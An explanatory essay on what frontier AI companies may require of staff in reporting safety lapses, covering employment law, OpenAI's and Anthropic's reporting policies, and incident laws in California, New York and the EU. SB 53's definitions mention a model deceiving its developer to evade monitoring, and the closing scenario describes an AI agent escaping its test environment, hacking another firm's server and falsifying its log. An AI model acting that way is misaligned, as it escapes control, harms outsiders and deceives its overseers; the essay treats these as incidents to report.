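# What AI companies may ask of their staff beyond the job, and what staff owe

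## What an employee owes by default, and what counts as extra

Frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, employ their staff under ordinary employment law. But they sometimes ask employees to take on extra duties, meaning duties outside the tasks they were hired to do. These include reporting safety breaches, helping outside investigators, keeping silent after leaving, and letting software record them at work. Employees make claims of their own, such as a right to refuse certain work or to warn the public about it. Whether a claim by either side is fair depends first on what the two owe each other when they have agreed nothing special. Californian law matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the state. English law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, differs on an important point.

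Suppose an engineer whose job is to make training runs faster is reading logs for that work and notices that a colleague skipped a safety test required by company rules. Nobody asked the engineer to look for this. Does the engineer have to tell anyone? May the company demand more, such as a written statement or an interview with an outside investigator? Which steps would be admirable but not required?

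### Obedience, confidence and loyalty

California put the duty of obedience into its Labor Code in 1937. Section 2856, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2856* (2025), requires an employee to "substantially comply with all the directions of his employer" if they are directions "concerning the service on which he is engaged". An employee need not obey where obedience is "impossible or unlawful" or "would impose new and unreasonable burdens upon the ...".

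The section gives the company a claim to obedience only when an instruction concerns "the service". An instruction to write down what the logs showed does so on any ordinary reading, but an instruction to hand over a personal phone probably doesn't. The last exception applies only to a burden that is both new and unreasonable. That leaves out one more form to fill in, which is hardly unreasonable, and punishing hours that came with the job from the first day, which may be unreasonable but aren't new. Even where no court will ever apply the section, its wording is a good guide to judging extra duties by whether the demand is connected to the job, whether it is lawful, whether the person can actually do it, and how much it adds to what the person took on.

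Employment contracts usually spell out the duty of confidentiality. In a typical example, from the English Court of Appeal's *Ranson v Customer Systems PLC* (2012), a graduate joining a software consultancy agreed to keep secret any confidential information belonging to the firm, its customers or its partners, during the job and afterwards. Even without such a clause, English courts imply a duty of good faith into every employment contract, as the human-resources publisher Brightmine explains in *Protecting the employer's interests*. That duty ends with the job, but a former employee still may not use or disclose trade secrets. Employers can ask for much more than this default. The Supreme Court of California's *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988) describes an agreement that required a manager to tell the company about his computer-related inventions, and sign over the rights to them,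 for a year after leaving.

By default, the engineer may not post logs on the internet but may share the information with a manager, since it already belongs to the company.

People tend to overestimate how much loyalty an employee owes. Jeremy Ranson, the employee in the English case, rose to be a divisional manager responsible for 59 per cent of his group's revenue. In his last weeks there, he lined up work for his own rival firm and told nobody. The trial judge held that he had broken a fiduciary duty, which is a duty of single-minded loyalty to another's interests. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because a company director owes that kind of loyalty but an employee does not owe it merely by being an employee. Each side must have regard to the other's interests without giving up its own, and the employee does this by doing the agreed job faithfully. The employer has a matching duty not to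 behave, without good reason, in a way likely to destroy the trust between them.

Loyalty to the company does not by itself make an engineer responsible for safety inspections, and it does not require the engineer to protect the company from embarrassment whatever the consequences.

### How at-will employment lets a company add duties

At-will employment is the default in the United States, according to the American Law Institute's *Employment Law*, a systematic statement of American rules by judges, academics and practising lawyers. Either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. In California, a job with no fixed term may be ended "at the will of either party on notice to the other" (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). The Supreme Court of California said in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000) that, without an agreement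 to the contrary, an employer may dismiss people "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently".

An employer that can dismiss someone for no reason can also make them choose between accepting a new duty and losing the job. In *DiGiacinto v. Ameriko-Omserv Corp* (1997), the California Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to a pay cut. Victor DiGiacinto supervised maintenance at Edwards Air Force Base for $23.97 an hour. After NASA, the client, suggested cutting his post, his employer kept him on with fewer responsibilities at $18.00. He went on working but refused to sign the letter setting out the new terms, and almost a year later he sued for the difference. The trial judge awarded him $19,820.40, but noted the irony that the company could lawfully have fired him. The appeal court reversed the award, reasoning that the letter ended the old contract and offered a new one, which DiGiacinto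 accepted by continuing to work. The power to dismiss carries a "lesser-included right" to insist on new terms for the future.

A federal court in Illinois had once taken the other view, that an employer whose worker rejects a change must either dismiss the worker or drop the change. The California judges quoted a New Mexico court's reply that such a rule would only encourage firing. That is true, but it also shows how weak the worker's consent is. Someone who stays because the rent is due, or because a visa depends on the job, has legally accepted the change without having much of a choice.

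The same reasoning could apply to a new duty as to a pay cut. Suppose a company writes to all staff that from next month everyone must report any skipped safety test within a day. On this reasoning, people who keep coming to work have agreed, and a duty that used to be extra becomes part of their contract without any negotiation.

The power has limits. The main one, stated in the Supreme Court of California's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc* (2009), is that a change of terms must not violate a statute or break an existing agreement. An employer also may not dismiss people for refusing to commit crimes. *Foley* traces that rule to the cases of a union agent who lost his job after refusing to lie to a legislative committee and an oil company employee who said he was fired for refusing to take part in price fixing. The law firm TroyGould (2018) describes another limit, from a dispute in which an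 employer had promised staff reduced quotas. The employer could fire them for a bad reason or no reason, but not for insisting on the promised reduction.

Under Section 2856, an engineer who declines a lawful but new and unreasonable burden breaks no duty, but the company can probably still dismiss the engineer. A claim for wrongful dismissal needs a policy that protects the public at large, and the Supreme Court of California observed in *Foley* that many statutes merely regulate dealings between private parties.

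### Must an employee report what others did?

Daniel Foley managed the Los Angeles branch of a data company. In January 1983, by his account, he told a vice president that the FBI was investigating Foley's new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer. The vice president told him to forget what he had heard. By March the company had fired him. The supervisor later pleaded guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fired Workers' Right to Sue Limited*.

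Foley argued that he had only done his duty. The court accepted that an employee is an agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, and that an agent must pass on all the information he has that is relevant to the work. But it rejected his claim that the dismissal violated public policy, because the duty served only the employer's private interest. (His separate claim, that the company had implicitly promised him job security, could go ahead.) The uncomfortable result is that a person may owe the company a report and lose the job for making it. The court did contrast Foley's position with that of people who report crimes to the authorities or expose unsafe practices, and reporting a skipped safety test on a powerful AI model looks more like those cases than like a report about a supervisor's past. Whistleblower statutes, which forbid punishing people for certain reports, also protect far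 more than the law did in 1988.

Under English law, employees by default need not volunteer their own past misconduct. The leading case is *Bell v Lever Brothers*, which reached the House of Lords in 1931. According to a case digest's entry for *Horcal Ltd v Gatland*, Lever Brothers dismissed the chairman of one of its subsidiaries with £30,000 in compensation and then discovered that he had been making secret profits at the subsidiary's expense, but he kept the compensation.

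In *Sybron Corporation v Rochem*, decided in 1983, the Court of Appeal held that employees have "no general duty" to tell the employer when a colleague misbehaves or breaks his contract. Whether an employee must report depends on the contract and on the employee's place in the hierarchy. The manager in that case had to report his subordinates' fraud, even though the report would have exposed his own part in it.

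The exact words of the contract can decide the matter. The judgment in *Ranson* collects examples:

- A butchers' manager who had promised to "promote, develop and extend" the company's interests had to report the managing director's misconduct.
- An insurance executive who had promised to disclose all the affairs of the group that he knew about had to report his own efforts to lure colleagues away.
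- A helmet salesman whose job description included advising on "competitor activity" would have had to report a rival's new helmet. He did not have to report the rival helmet that he was designing himself in his spare time.

The last result is faintly absurd, but it follows from taking the agreed job seriously.

The High Court took a stricter view in *Tesco Stores v Pook*, holding that directors and senior employees must disclose breaches of trust (summarised in Brightmine's *Contracts of employment*). In *Ranson*, a higher court later held that even a very senior post did not create the duty without a basis in the contract. In response, Russell-Cooke's *Do employees owe a duty of fidelity to their employer* (2012) advised employers to add a contract term requiring employees to report both their own and colleagues' misconduct. K&L Gates' *Case Alert The Basildon Academies v Amadi* (2015)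 also told employers to draft clear terms, after a tribunal had again found no general duty to confess.

An English engineer of ordinary rank whose contract doesn't mention reporting probably has no legal duty to report the skipped test. If the engineer leads the team that skipped it, *Sybron* points towards a duty, though less firmly than it would for fraud. In California the agent's duty is broader as written, but "relevant to the work" is open to argument. If somebody dropped a test to save time on the engineer's own training run, that is plainly relevant to a job about speed, but a test that another team dropped on another model may not be.

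When employees have no duty to volunteer information, a company can usually get it by asking. If a manager in California says "tell me what you saw in the logs", the request is a direction about the engineer's service, and section 2856 requires the engineer to answer.

### When a policy binds like a contract

Companies often put extra duties, and the protections that go with them, into a policy that nobody signs. Under *DiGiacinto*, the duties become binding when the company gives notice of them and the employee stays. The company's promises to staff require more proof.

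John Guz had worked for the engineering group Bechtel for over twenty years when it closed his unit. Bechtel's rules stated that employees had no agreement "guaranteeing continuous service", but other documents described in detail how the company would rank people for layoff and help them find other posts in the group. The Supreme Court of California held that when an employer circulates formal policies to its staff, "a strong inference may arise" that it means them to rely on those policies as terms of employment. A disclaimer is evidence against that inference but does not settle the question. Bechtel had labelled one document "Guidelines" and given it mainly to supervisors, which suggested that it was not binding. But the document ran to at least six single-spaced pages, its cover letter suggested that it was corporate policy, and employees had seen the company follow it, so a jury could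 find that it bound the company. One executive's vague statement that Bechtel let people go only for good reason did not count. Even a binding policy commits an employer only to what the policy contains, and nothing in Bechtel's documents limited its freedom to close a unit.

By that test, a detailed rule against retaliation (harming an employee because of a report or a refusal) sent to all staff has a fair chance of binding the company. A chief executive's warm words at a staff meeting have very little chance of doing so. A safety framework written mainly for people outside the company falls somewhere between the two, and an employee relying on it would have to show that the company meant its staff to rely on it.

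Even a binding policy may not last. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers job security for as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the promise in 1992 without proving any such change. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California allowed this by four votes to three. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits employees have already earned. Arizona's highest court had decided the opposite a year earlier, reasoning that a promise the employer can cancel at will is hardly a promise. That seems closer to how employees experience such a policy. In California, though, the engineer should check whether the protection is still in force on the day of the report.

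### Four sources and three strengths

The engineer's obligations can come from the contract (including the duties of loyalty and confidentiality that courts read into it), company policy, statute, or morality. Under each of these, a particular act may be required, permitted, or supererogatory, which means it is good to do but nobody can blame a person for not doing it.

A protected disclosure is different from a duty to report, though people often confuse them. A law that forbids retaliation for a report creates a protected disclosure, which makes reporting safer but doesn't require it. A duty to report needs a separate basis, such as a contract term or the rules that some regulated professions impose. Contractual, legal and moral considerations can also conflict. Sending company logs to a journalist, for example, might breach the contract and fall outside any statute's protection but still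 be morally right.

The engineer has a strong moral reason to tell a manager about the skipped test. They may be the only person who has noticed, the possible harm is serious, and sending an email takes little effort. Most people would call that required, whatever the contract says. The moral case for acting weakens as it demands more of the engineer and as the evidence gets weaker, for example if another team might have run the test without it appearing in the logs. Spending weekends reconstructing what happened would be admirable. Resigning publicly over one line in a log would be brave but might be a mistake.

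Companies have a reason to blur the line between what employees owe and what is extra, since an employer with an inspiring mission can get extra work out of people by describing it as what any responsible colleague owes. Employees can blur the line too, by treating a strong moral conviction as though it came with legal protection, which it often doesn't.

With any particular demand, it helps to ask:

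1. **Who is asking?** A line manager, the board, a regulator and an outside investigator do not have the same claim on the engineer, and a colleague's expectation may be no claim at all.
2. **On what authority?** There should be a contract term, a policy in force, a statute or a moral argument that someone can point to. If the only basis is the threat of dismissal, that is worth knowing.
3. **What does it cost the employee?** The cost may be time, privacy, money, reputation or future work, and section 2856's "new and unreasonable burdens" sets the measure.
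4. **Does the employee have the means to comply?** A duty to report a skipped test presupposes access to the results, somewhere to send the report, and working hours in which to write it.
5. **What happens to someone who fails?** A reminder from a manager is one thing. Dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of shares already earned needs a far better justification, above all when the failure was an honest mistake.

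## OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on reporting safety concerns

Company policy may require the engineer to report a skipped safety test even when neither the contract nor the general law does. By July 2026 two frontier AI companies had published their policies on reporting concerns. OpenAI released a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a thirteen-page version on 12 January 2026. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company manages the risks of its most capable models. It revised the reporting policy in February 2026. Both companies promise not to punish people who report. It is much less clear whether they also require people to report, and OpenAI now requires less than it did in 2024.

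### What OpenAI asks for and what it expects

In the first version, OpenAI (2024) told staff that they "have a responsibility to speak up" about misconduct and any other violation of law or company policy. Its examples included violations of company rules on the safe development, testing or use of AI, and it added, "When in doubt, speak up." So an OpenAI engineer in 2024 had a duty to report the skipped test, whether the colleague had skipped it on purpose or forgotten it.

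The revised policy from OpenAI (2026) divides concerns into two categories. Misconduct covers breaches of law and company policy, but a breach of a policy about AI counts only if it is intentional. The new category, AI safety concerns, covers any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for handling severe risks.

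Under the heading "Our Responsibility to Speak Up", OpenAI asks staff to raise both safety concerns and misconduct, but it states a firm expectation only for misconduct: "We expect you to tell us about conduct that might violate those policies." Raising safety concerns is "appropriate and encouraged", and OpenAI asks for this only when ordinary discussion has failed to deal with them. It does expect people to raise concerns "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way", but that is about how they do it.

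Whether the engineer is expected to report now depends largely on why the colleague skipped the test, which a log rarely shows. OpenAI partly deals with this by telling staff to report even when they aren't sure something is misconduct. Breaking the law counts as misconduct even when it's unintentional, and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. An accidental lapse under the Preparedness Framework may therefore be misconduct. Engineers should be able to tell without a lawyer whether the company expects a report.

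OpenAI says it treats safety concerns more gently because judging them takes a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. That is a good reason when the question is whether a safeguard is strong enough, but a poor one when a required test didn't happen, which is a matter of fact. The list of misconduct also produces odd results. OpenAI expects staff to report a colleague who uses an unapproved communication channel or hides a relationship that creates a conflict of interest, but it only encourages them to report an accidental gap in safety testing.

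OpenAI's policy lists no penalty if the engineer keeps quiet. But misconduct includes breaking company policy, so OpenAI could argue that ignoring an expectation in a policy is misconduct. That argument is weak for ordinary staff but stronger for managers, whom the company expects to "promptly escalate issues".

### Anthropic's "may" and its table of roles

Anthropic tells employees that they "may report" suspected noncompliance with the RSP, which on its own permits reporting but doesn't require it. But in the same policy's table of roles, Anthropic lists reporting as a task of every employee and tells managers to escalate immediately.

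The policy's enforcement clause applies to silence only if silence breaks the policy. A manager who doesn't pass on a report clearly breaks it, but the policy can be read two ways for the engineer who stays silent. Perhaps the table assigns a task, so that failing to do it is a breach, or perhaps it only summarises who does what and the sentence with "may" sets the rule. Anthropic could settle the question by changing one word, but as written, the second reading is better. Anthropic gave managers an instruction and could have given engineers one too, and it would be unfair to discipline people for not doing something the company had told them they "may" do.

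Under at-will employment, Anthropic could probably dismiss a California engineer who stayed silent without relying on the clause. The clause's wording matters more for whether the engineer had fair warning.

The policy is also narrow. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff on raising concerns, called it partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) because lawbreaking and other misconduct fall under separate policies that Anthropic had not made public. Any wider duty to report would have to come from those policies.

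Even a safety problem may fall outside Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel, which the company describes as a place to report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's transparency website describes the RSP as voluntary and names a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one the company uses to comply with SB 53. An engineer reporting a problem with a required test may therefore need to know which document required it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists four revisions between April and July 2026. Staff who are merely permitted to report can manage with a policy that changes this often, but if they could be punished for staying silent, they would have to keep up with every revision.

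### Following a report through each company

OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary research, product and launch discussions. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who the reporter is. Staff who suspect misconduct can also go to a manager, HR, Legal or the security investigators.

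If OpenAI treats the skipped test as misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and gives the case to an investigation team. The team collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and settles the outcome with the appropriate manager. The engineer should normally get an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, the company may follow up 30 to 45 days after closing the case to check whether the person who made the report has suffered for it.

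OpenAI handles a safety concern differently. Compliance and relevant experts consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and if they did, the matter can end there. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. If the launch team knew about the skipped test and accepted the risk, an investigator would want to know who skipped it and whether the rules allowed that, but a safety review might stop once it was clear that the team knew. This process is sensible when an employee disagrees with a decision that competent people made carefully, but it doesn't help when those people's judgement is the problem.

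OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious misconduct. Compliance and the experts decide whether to send a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The company told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that staff can report to a board member or committee, but its published list of channels doesn't include this option. AIWI complained in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that people who disagree with an outcome have no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee.

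At Anthropic, discussing a suspected breach informally doesn't trigger an investigation. Telling a manager may have more effect than telling a teammate, because managers must escalate, but an engineer who wants an investigation has to make a formal report. According to AIWI's account of the December 2025 version, the engineer can do this anonymously through a system from the outside vendor NAVEX. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if it is about that officer.

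Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed to describe anything like an executive risk officer in detail. But an officer in charge of the RSP has an interest in finding that nobody broke it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, gives Anthropic zero out of ten on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a line to a board committee. It also gives Anthropic zero on whether the company promises to acknowledge reports within a week and zero on whether it promises feedback within three months.

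Staff at both companies may report safety concerns to the government. OpenAI tells its staff they need not notify the company first, and points them to the California Attorney General's hotline for violations of SB 53 and potentially catastrophic safety problems. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic full marks for explaining outside reporting channels and for protecting reports to regulators and AI safety bodies.

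Neither company offers much protection to someone who goes to a journalist. Anthropic scores zero for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. OpenAI discusses public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law protects it in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. When it announced the revision, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason. That reason is serious when the secret would help somebody copy a powerful model, but weak when the only secret is that a test didn't happen.

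Anthropic also protects people who refuse work that they believe would breach its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI protects those who refuse to take part in misconduct. Either rule should help an engineer whose manager tells them to skip the next test, though neither covers refusal on broader moral grounds.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10. These are the averages for the five American companies in the index:

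| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gives zero wherever it has no information, and it relies partly on a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine companies completed the latest one. At least one score seems inconsistent with the published text, since OpenAI gets zero for anonymous two-way reporting even though its policy describes it. A high score shows that reporting looks safe on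 paper, but none of the 29 items covers whether staff must report.

Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct, which also covers DeepMind, describes channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. In the Future of Life Institute questionnaire of November 2025, Google DeepMind described internal rules that set deadlines for handling reports and let staff go to regulators if the company misses them. These rules sound better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's published policy, but outsiders can't check them while they stay private. By July 2026 the institute was giving Google a score of zero on acknowledging reports within seven days.

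Meta's whistleblower policy is available to the people it covers but not to the public. Meta told the institute that it was developing another procedure for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and catastrophic dangers. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but all reports will ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, even if the complaint is about the Chief AI Officer. The institute also judged that Meta undermined its reasonable policy scores by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the employer.

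xAI has stated publicly that its employees can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Its private policy is thinner than the others, going by its own answers in November 2025. It explicitly covered violations of law but not violations of the company's safety framework, and it named no specific forms of retaliation as forbidden. xAI didn't answer the 2026 questionnaire, so its score rests on those older answers.

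The institute doesn't grade Microsoft, but it cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of openness about whistleblowing. Such openness includes publishing yearly statistics. All nine companies in the index score zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a public appeal to publish whistleblowing policies, describes interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. A "large share" did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One person wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. A former insider said that managers were automatically told who had taken training on internal whistleblowing, which is likely to discourage staff from taking it.

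AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity probably trust their employer less than their colleagues do. The interviews show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. AIWI has since invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey on whether they know the reporting channels and what stops them from speaking up. The survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, should produce better numbers, though still only from volunteers.

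The Future of Life Institute sends its questionnaires to companies, so the answers can't show what staff believe, but they do hint at whether staff know about the reporting policies. Meta gets full marks for training staff in its reporting system, and the other eight companies get zero. A zero may only mean that the institute found no evidence of training, but telling staff about a policy is a basic step. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI lists informing workers of the policy every year as an example of a healthy risk culture.

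Distrust of internal reporting may also be rational. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who had reported internally made up over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That share is high partly because most whistleblowers start inside the company. Among people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, about three quarters had first tried to deal with the matter internally. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't measure the risk to any one person who reports, but they do show that people who use the official channel can still face retaliation.

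AIWI also looked at six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six tried internal channels first and went outside later, and in every case the company changed something. That is an encouraging sign that speaking up helps, but such a sample leaves out anyone who reported internally, got nowhere and gave up.

OpenAI's revision improved its written rules. AIWI judged that the company had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. But it still found no appeal process and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable when the employment contract lets the company dismiss staff at will.

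### Should a company make reporting compulsory?

One argument for a duty to report is that few people see a skipped test, so if the engineer keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else will ever find out. A duty also makes the report easier to defend among colleagues, because the engineer was following a rule. Someone who chose to report may look like they turned on a teammate.

But people who fear punishment for silence may report everything to protect themselves. Compliance would then need to sort through hundreds of vague worries, which would delay its response to the report about the skipped test. Some evidence suggests that a large number of reports isn't a bad sign in itself. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major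 lawsuits. However, well-run companies may have both more reports and less trouble, and the link doesn't show what would happen if a company started punishing silence. OpenAI and Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing how many reports they receive and how many lead to action.

The worry about informing on colleagues is harder to answer. Safety research depends on people admitting mistakes early, and people who know their colleagues must report every lapse have a reason to hide their own. A broad duty would also cover much more than safety. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes leaks to the media, so a firm duty to report misconduct would require employees to turn in a friend who had told a journalist about a danger the company was ignoring.

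Requiring staff to report internally can also leave those who comply exposed to retaliation. The US Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal statute for financial whistleblowers, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Other laws, including SB 53, fill part of this gap for AI staff. Still, a company that orders people to report internally takes on a moral duty to protect them.

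These objections do not rule out a narrow duty to report. It would apply when an employee knows that somebody has broken a written safety requirement, and the employee could fulfil the duty by sending one message to someone outside the team. The company would not punish honest misjudgements or late reports. If it punished late reports, an employee who hesitated at first could not report later without confessing to a breach. Reporting disagreements about whether a safeguard is good enough would stay voluntary. Managers would have a greater duty, as they already do at both companies, because nobody else may hear of a report that a manager doesn't pass on.

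OpenAI's split between misconduct and safety concerns comes fairly close to this, but it draws the line in the wrong place, because bystanders have to judge whether a colleague broke an AI safety rule on purpose. They usually can't know that, though they can often see whether a required test took place.

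## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

Frontier AI companies may make their staff report safety lapses partly because California, New York and the European Union require the companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. These laws put the duty on the company and set no penalty for an engineer who notices an incident and doesn't report it. But a company can only report what someone inside it has noticed and passed on, so it has to instruct staff to report incidents internally. In California, employees must follow such instructions if they concern the job.

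### California's definition and deadlines

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), changes them or takes them, and death or injury results.
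- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

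A skipped safety test falls well below these high thresholds. It may still breach the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million, the same maximum as for breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

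The duty affects staff mainly through the framework, in which a large developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and which internal practices ensure that it does so. Once the company assigns a team a task in the framework, it can break the law if the team doesn't do it, so it has a good reason to make the task compulsory.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law defines a critical safety incident the same way California does but gives developers far less time to report one. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident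 to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that it has.

A company in California might argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until its lawyers had finished classifying it. In New York, a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred can start the reporting period while the lawyers are still arguing, so it is risky for staff to leave a worrying observation sitting in someone's inbox.

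New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Wiley Rein reads this as an additional duty, so a company that has called the police must still file its 72-hour report. Penalties for large developers go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

One clause preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. The wording does not exclude the company's own staff, so an engineer who reported a problem has reason to keep a record of when they did so, in a form that company rules allow.

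### The European Union's rules on incidents and staff

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on incidents. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems and mentions Article 55 separately. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

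A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta has not, and must show in some other way that it complies.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets these deadlines for a first report:

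| What the model led to | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company has to provide an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

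The EU rules cover many events that the American laws leave out, because a single death or a serious hack is enough to require a report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss needs no report of its own, and companies have to include data on near misses only when these form a pattern connected with a serious incident. They still need staff to record each near miss, because otherwise they couldn't find the pattern. The code also notes that evidence is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of an incident.

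The code also covers how a company organises its staff, which the American laws mostly leave to the company. It calls for clear responsibilities at every level. In the model arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, while the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates and delegate parts of that responsibility to operational managers. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how well this works. Everyone with these responsibilities should get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

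Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. In such a culture, for example, staff can challenge decisions about risk, the company acts on internal reports, and anonymous surveys find that people feel comfortable raising concerns. The company also does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment.

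These are only examples of what a healthy culture looks like, so a signatory that falls short on one hasn't necessarily broken the code. The EU's whistleblower directive gives firmer protection to staff whose contracts come under EU law. The chairs who led the drafting of the code still saw gaps in the directive and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, which now has an online tool for whistleblowers. The directive doesn't protect Google DeepMind's staff in London, who have to rely on British whistleblowing law.

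### An agent outside its test environment on a Monday morning

Suppose a large Californian company also operates its models in New York and sells them in the EU. At 9:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, one of its engineers sees an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, connecting to a computer outside its test environment. Nobody was testing whether the agent would try to get out. At 15:00 the security team finds that the agent broke into another firm's server and falsified its own activity log to avoid detection. On Wednesday at 10:00 a safety committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

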